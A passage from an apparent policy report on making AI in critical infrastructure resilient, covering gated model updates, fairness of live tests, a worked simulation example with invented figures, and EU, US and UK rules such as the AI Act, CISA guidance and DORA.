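4. An independent team tests the new version on the kind of incident that prompted the update, on older incidents and on ordinary days.
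5. The new version runs beside the old one for a time without controlling anything.
6. If it is better at the first task and no worse than an agreed limit at the others, the operator releases it in stages and keeps the old version ready.

The gate makes slow poisoning harder, because the checked records and old examples don't all come from the attacker. It catches forgetting only if the tests include the forgotten skill. It also produces evidence about one fixed version, which then stays in service for months.

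A team that keeps trying can pass the gate by luck. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.95²⁰). The independent team should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep some tests in reserve.

The main drawback is delay, which is serious if attackers find a new weakness on Monday and the gate takes until Friday. While the full model waits for the gate, the operator can allow small automatic corrections. For instance, the live system could add up to 50 megawatts to its forecast if recent forecasts have been too low. An attacker who corrupted this correction could shift the forecast by no more than 50 megawatts.

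Another option is to test new abilities before anyone needs them. Mujumdar and colleagues designed a robot with preinstalled hidden actions. If a hazard leaves it with no way to reach its goal, it can return to a safe waypoint while working out which of these actions would help. If the matter is urgent, it can unlock them at once. Engineers could verify each action in advance, although they would still need to test combinations. The robot cannot overcome a hazard if none of its installed actions helps.

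### Who bears the harm

In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb pointed out that a whole can gain from the failure of its parts. Each plane crash makes later flights safer, but the passengers on the crashed plane gain nothing. The same is true of AI in public services. Waymo used what it learned from the San Francisco power cut to improve its software, but some of the harm fell on the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

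Deliberate tests make this easier to justify by the total harm avoided, but not to each person put at risk. Suppose a live test has a 1% chance of cutting power to 2,000 homes for an hour, an average loss of 20 home-hours. What the operator learns from the test halves the yearly chance, from 5% to 2.5%, of a blackout that would affect 500,000 homes for four hours. That saves an average of 50,000 home-hours a year. Almost any operator would accept that exchange, but one of the 2,000 homes may have a patient on a ventilator, who faces the risk of the test for everyone else's benefit.

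Jin and Lee recommend that if a test can only be run in a live system, its organisers should get users' consent and have a fallback ready. A bank can ask customers to volunteer for a trial, but a grid operator can't get consent from everyone on a power line, and people who pass a robotaxi on the street haven't agreed to take part in a test. The grid operator can at least run a simulation first, exclude homes with medical equipment, announce the test and compensate anyone it harms. It should also rotate tests between districts, because always choosing the one that complains least would be unfair.

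Harm from accidental failures is harder to distribute fairly. If the company that learns from a failure also pays for the damage, it has a reason to prefer learning from simulators and near misses, which cost it less. A company that pays nothing may find it cheaper to let the public discover its system's faults.

### Measuring gain in the invented region

After the evening on which the forecast was 400 megawatts too low, the operator wants to know whether its system has improved because of the lesson. Forecasts next winter won't settle this, because the winter may be milder and the model would have received routine updates anyway. Flowerday and colleagues point out that there is often only one physical system to measure, so a comparison needs a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the real system), a change that engineers can reverse, or a separate system without the change. The operator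 uses a simulator:

1. Before the winter, an independent team writes 200 stress tests. Half involve wrong weather data or unusual demand, and the rest involve other trouble, such as lightning or a telecom failure. The engineers who build the AI never see them.
2. The team runs the current system through all 200 and records how much electricity customers would not receive in each. It keeps the results secret.
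3. After the incident, the team checks the simulator by feeding it the wrong temperature from that evening. If it does not show a shortage of about 400 megawatts, the team has to correct it and repeat the first runs.
4. The engineers prepare two new versions. Both get the same routine updates. One also gets the lesson, which consists of corrected records, training on similar evenings and readings from local thermometers. The comparison version gets the same amount of extra training on ordinary evenings.
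5. The team runs both versions through the same 200 tests, with the same simulator settings as before.

The team reports average and worst results separately, and it has agreed with the operator beforehand that no test may leave more than 3,500 megawatt-hours undelivered. The invented results, in undelivered megawatt-hours, are:

| | Before the incident | After, without the lesson | After, with the lesson |
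|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and demand tests, average | 400 | 380 | 250 |
| Weather and demand tests, worst | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Other tests, average | 300 | 290 | 290 |
| Other tests, worst | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,200 |

In the weather and demand tests, the average loss fell by 150 megawatt-hours. Routine updates and ordinary training accounted for 20 of those, and the lesson itself accounted for the other 130. If the difference between the two new versions has a standard deviation of 300 megawatt-hours across the 100 tests, the standard error of the average difference is 30, so the 130 megawatt-hour gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

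The worst result in the other tests is above the limit. It comes from a test in which the telecom network fails at midday and the new version keeps using a mild thermometer reading that is hours out of date. The average over all 200 tests fell from 350 to 270, so looking only at the average would have hidden this failure. The operator should not release the new version until it rejects old readings. The team then has to check the correction with new tests, since the engineers already know about this test.

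One good result could also be specific to one incident, so the operator should repeat the procedure after later ones. *RESMETRIC* (2025) describes a tool that scores whether a system's resilience rises over successive disruptions. The score is above 1 only if resilience rises every time, so a system that goes from 60 to 61 to 62 scores higher than one that goes from 60 to 90 to 89. The grid operator would learn more from comparing the versions with and without the lesson than from this score. If the version with the lesson does better after most incidents, and no worst loss exceeds the limit, the operator has good evidence that its system is antifragile towards wrong forecasts. It would need separate tests to support the same claim about cyberattacks.

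## What laws and standards require

No law would require the hypothetical grid operator to run its 200 stress tests. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for AI in infrastructure, but its duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. US agencies mostly offer advice. Finance has the strongest rules on technology suppliers, and some of those rules already apply.

### When the AI Act covers infrastructure

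Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Its use can be listed in Annex III, which includes AI intended as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do.

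The 2024 text defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The invented operator's dispatch AI seems to qualify, because a bad instruction could cut power to a hospital. But Recital 55, in the Act's non-binding introduction, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it and "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A grid can't function without dispatch, so on this reading the Act could cover a pressure monitor but not the dispatch AI. A court would probably give more weight to the definition, but the operator could argue that the recital excludes its AI.

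A listed system is also not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) makes this judgement itself and must document it.

Other infrastructure AI falls outside the main duties. In finance, the list covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. Cars, trains and aircraft stay under their own safety laws, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance is mainly a matter for vehicle law. The EU must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it next revises those laws. It moved machinery to the same arrangement in 2026 to avoid overlapping rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

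### Robustness, oversight and incident reports

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that come from interaction with people or other systems, but it sets no numerical threshold. It allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but doesn't require them to. A provider could therefore comply without a backup if it made the system robust in some other way. A provider that does install a backup doesn't have to measure how often the backup and the main system fail together.

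The same article covers feedback loops, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. If the invented operator retrains its forecasting AI offline on the misleading meter records and releases a new version, the AI arguably doesn't "continue to learn". The Act's separate requirement for good training data might still apply, as long as somebody notices the records are wrong.

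Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, override them and stop them in a safe state. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't say how many people are needed, so a company could comply and still be as short-staffed in a blackout as Waymo was in San Francisco.

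Providers have to report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if the system may have caused a death. The limit is two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Even severe blackouts usually end, so a four-hour power cut might not count as irreversible, although the provider would still have to report serious harm to someone's health or to property. Near misses don't count, so providers would not have to report a forecast error that control room staff corrected in time.

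### A postponed start

The high-risk duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before that date. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

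- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, including electricity, water and road traffic.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products.

Other parts of the Act are going ahead. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian telecoms regulator AKOS, lists 2 December 2026 as the date for new prohibitions and for a deadline on labelling AI-generated content.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. That is fair, because "as resilient as possible" is hard to apply until someone specifies what a provider has to test. But companies are installing AI in infrastructure now and will make many design decisions before any of these duties apply.

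Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already in use before the start date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. Suppose the grid operator, a private company, installs its AI in November 2027. If engineers redesign the AI after a blackout, the company takes on the full set of duties. Otherwise, it may never have to. The exemption saves companies from rebuilding systems that work, but it also gives them a reason to avoid improving them after failures.

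### Advice from CISA and NIST

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published guidance for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, on 3 December 2025. The partners come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is more specific about fallbacks than the AI Act. Its main advice to operators includes:

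- Make sure that every process with AI can go back to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for when it should.
- Plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and add its possible failures to existing safety and emergency procedures.
- Send data out of the control network to the AI, instead of giving the AI a permanent way in.
- Train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses, and to keep their manual skills.
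- Negotiate contracts in which suppliers disclose the AI in their products, and let the operator switch it off.

The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They recommend limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop. The Swiss autopilot, which activates reserves while staff watch, probably goes further than the agencies would like, although its record so far is good.

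The document states that all of this is voluntary, and it focuses on the operator and its suppliers. CISA warns that AI can couple actions more tightly and so increase the risk of cascading failure, as Perrow's theory would predict, but it doesn't recommend that companies test jointly for cascades. Its worked example is an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness, but none for how well the plant runs when the AI is wrong or unavailable. These targets may be reasonable for a maintenance tool, but they would be a poor model for a dispatch system.

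The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes US technical guidance, is at an earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), dated 7 April 2026, announced a version of NIST's voluntary AI risk framework for critical infrastructure, called a profile. The plan covers graceful degradation, fail-safe operation and a common vocabulary for different sectors. Its examples include vehicles with redundant safety systems and simple, predictable fail-safe controllers. NIST invited companies and researchers to join a discussion group, but it does not seem to have published a draft profile by early December. The finished profile will only list practices for operators "to consider".

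Voluntary guidance can still matter because a utility can copy CISA's list into a contract, and a court or insurer may ask why a company ignored it. However, the companies that most need the advice may be less likely than others to follow it.

### Banks and their technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It covers computer systems in general, including AI. Companies must keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, and plan how to leave suppliers that support important functions. Most must test their continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch to backup systems. After a major incident that disrupts their core activities, they must review the causes and identify improvements.

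DORA also lets European supervisors directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks may use their models through a cloud company on the list. Supervisors can inspect a designated supplier and recommend changes, but the supplier can decline if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the service. That threat is less credible when hundreds of banks depend on the same supplier, because carrying it out could cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent.

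Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Its rules took effect in January 2025 and require suppliers to run scenario tests and exercises with a sample of their financial customers. But the rules bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it, and by January 2026 it had designated none. That month the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and called for AI-specific stress tests. The regime would be suited to addressing the dependence on a few cloud suppliers that the Bank of England's survey found.

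In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for AI. OCC (2026) uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. NIST is also changing its vocabulary because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The OCC's framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

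One of the framework's six pillars is resilience, meaning a bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from an AI failure while critical work continues. The framework's considerations are illustrative and leave much to the examiner's judgement. They don't require a bank to add up its AI risks across the company. Even if they did, an examiner looking at one bank would see only part of a problem shared by fifty banks.

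### The Carnegie and ARI proposals

Pendleton and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argued on 3 December 2026 that federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations should build resilience into infrastructure AI now, before changing it becomes too expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Their agenda applies established practices for reducing the risks of new technology. They think the current boom can pay for these measures, but that the opportunity won't last.

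The comparison is persuasive on cost, because adding a separate power line or a manual control to a building plan is much cheaper than adding it to a finished building. The comparison is less helpful for deciding which protections to require, since anyone writing detailed internet rules for utilities in 1995 would probably have got many of them wrong. Requirements for outcomes, such as running for a day without the AI, should stay useful longer than requirements for particular software.

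ARI wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside energy, water and others. Its case uses four tests that CISA proposed for new sectors:

1. The sector's assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disruption would seriously harm security, the economy, public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions don't manage the sector's risks adequately.
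4. The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

ARI's proposed sector includes model developers, data centres, makers of specialised chips, and services that deliver AI to customers. Designation would give the sector a lead agency and channels for sharing information about threats, but would not by itself impose safety duties. ARI therefore also asks Congress to let the government set security baselines.

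The second test is easy to pass, but the third is debatable. Cloud companies, telecoms and power suppliers already belong to designated sectors, and a new sector could divide responsibility further. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. ARI wants CISA to lead on cybersecurity. Its proposal focuses on attacks, but many of the failures that spread furthest, such as the AWS and Microsoft outages, began with ordinary mistakes.

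*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026, makes 18 recommendations after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The coalition wants operational resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security. It also wants the government to enable more AI-based cyber defence, which would bring security companies more business.

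There is a reasonable case against new duties. They cost money that a small water company might spend better on a spare pump, and paperwork can take engineers away from the equipment. Rules may also take effect before anyone knows how to comply. CISA points out that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and the EU delayed its duties partly for lack of standards. If only a few expensive products can pass certification, the rules could also push every operator towards the same AI and create a risk of common-cause failure.

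These are stronger arguments against detailed, uniform rules than against any duty at all. A government could start by requiring the largest operators to show that they can continue an essential service without their AI for a stated time. Each operator could choose its own method, which would allow for different designs.

### Testing the rules against the mechanisms

The table compares the AI Act, CISA's guidance and DORA on four kinds of evidence that would help show whether infrastructure can survive an AI failure and improve afterward.

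| Evidence | AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | CISA's guidance (voluntary) | DORA (applies now, finance only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent backups | Redundancy is optional, with no test of independence | Non-AI fallback and alternative sensors | Backup systems and regular tests of switching to them |
| Cascade tests across companies | None | None | Supervisors may organise exercises |
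| Rehearsed manual operation | Trained overseers, but no drill | Manual fallback and skills | Yearly continuity tests, not specifically without AI |
| Improvement after incidents | Investigation and correction of serious incidents | Updated models and plans | Review of major incidents and their causes |

None of the three requires an operator to measure how often its main system and its backup fail together, so an operator could count a second AI as redundancy even if it made many of the same mistakes as the first. IEC 61508, an older international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is stricter and includes a method for estimating the share of failures that would disable every copy at once. Regulators could ask for a similar estimate for AI, although there is no established way to make one for rare failures.

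Some electricity rules that don't mention AI are also useful. Under an EU regulation from 2017, grid operators need telephone links that work for at least 24 hours without outside power. Such links would have prevented much of the trouble in the invented region, where the exchanges' batteries lasted three hours. Mandatory standards in North America require the main grid operators to show every year that they can work with their backup control facilities for at least two hours. But if the backup control room runs the same AI as the main one, this test won't show whether staff can manage without it.

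The rules on learning from incidents fit antifragility least well. A company can investigate an incident, make a correction and end its review without checking whether the changed system copes better with a new stressor. The AI Act and DORA do require it to look for the cause. A regulator could also ask it to compare the system before and after the correction, as in the example of the hypothetical operator.

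### Why compliance doesn't add up

Suppose two countries each have 50 companies, and each company has an AI failure on one day in 1,000, the most the rules allow. In the first country, the companies use unrelated systems that fail independently. At least one company has a failure on about 49 days in 1,000, but five or more fail together only about once in 500 million days. In the second country, all 50 companies rent the same model and every failure is a failure of that model, so all 50 fail together on one day in 1,000.

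Every company in both countries has failed on one day in 1,000 and complies with the rule. An inspector who checked only the failure rates of all 50 companies could not tell the two countries apart. The inspector would have to compare the dates of the failures or ask who supplies each company's model.

Companies can also have emergency plans that work separately but not together. The invented grid operator might plan to restore power within six hours, using the telephones. The telecom company might plan to run the telephones on batteries for three hours, because it expects the power to be back by then. Each plan could satisfy an auditor who accepts its assumption about the other company. Together, the plans leave three hours without telephones and perhaps no way to restore the power.

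The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires companies that governments identify as critical to consider, in their risk assessments, how far they and other sectors depend on each other. It exempts banks and digital infrastructure from this duty because other EU laws cover them. A written assessment could reveal the mismatch between three hours and six, but it is less likely to reveal that 50 data centres disconnect at the same voltage, because each site's own plan would describe disconnection as the safe response.

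To find such problems, companies need a joint test. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for mapping the infrastructure behind AI and stress-testing it so that one failed component doesn't cause a system-wide outage. The North American grid industry holds a large security exercise, GridEx, every two years, but taking part is voluntary. A regulator could begin with a desk exercise in which the grid operator, the telecom company and the cloud provider each state what they would do, hour by hour, after losing the others' services. This would be cheap and would reveal the missing three hours. Finding the shared voltage threshold would take a simulation with each site's real settings.

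Companies have good reasons to hesitate before disclosing what they depend on. A map of everyone's dependencies would be valuable to an attacker, and a supplier may not want competitors to learn its weaknesses. The regulator could keep the full map and give each company only the findings that affect it.

It would also need authority over all the participants, which is often missing. In the invented region, an energy regulator supervises one part of the loop, a telecom regulator supervises another, and perhaps nobody supervises the third. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It still lists sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of AI developers, deployers and users as future work.
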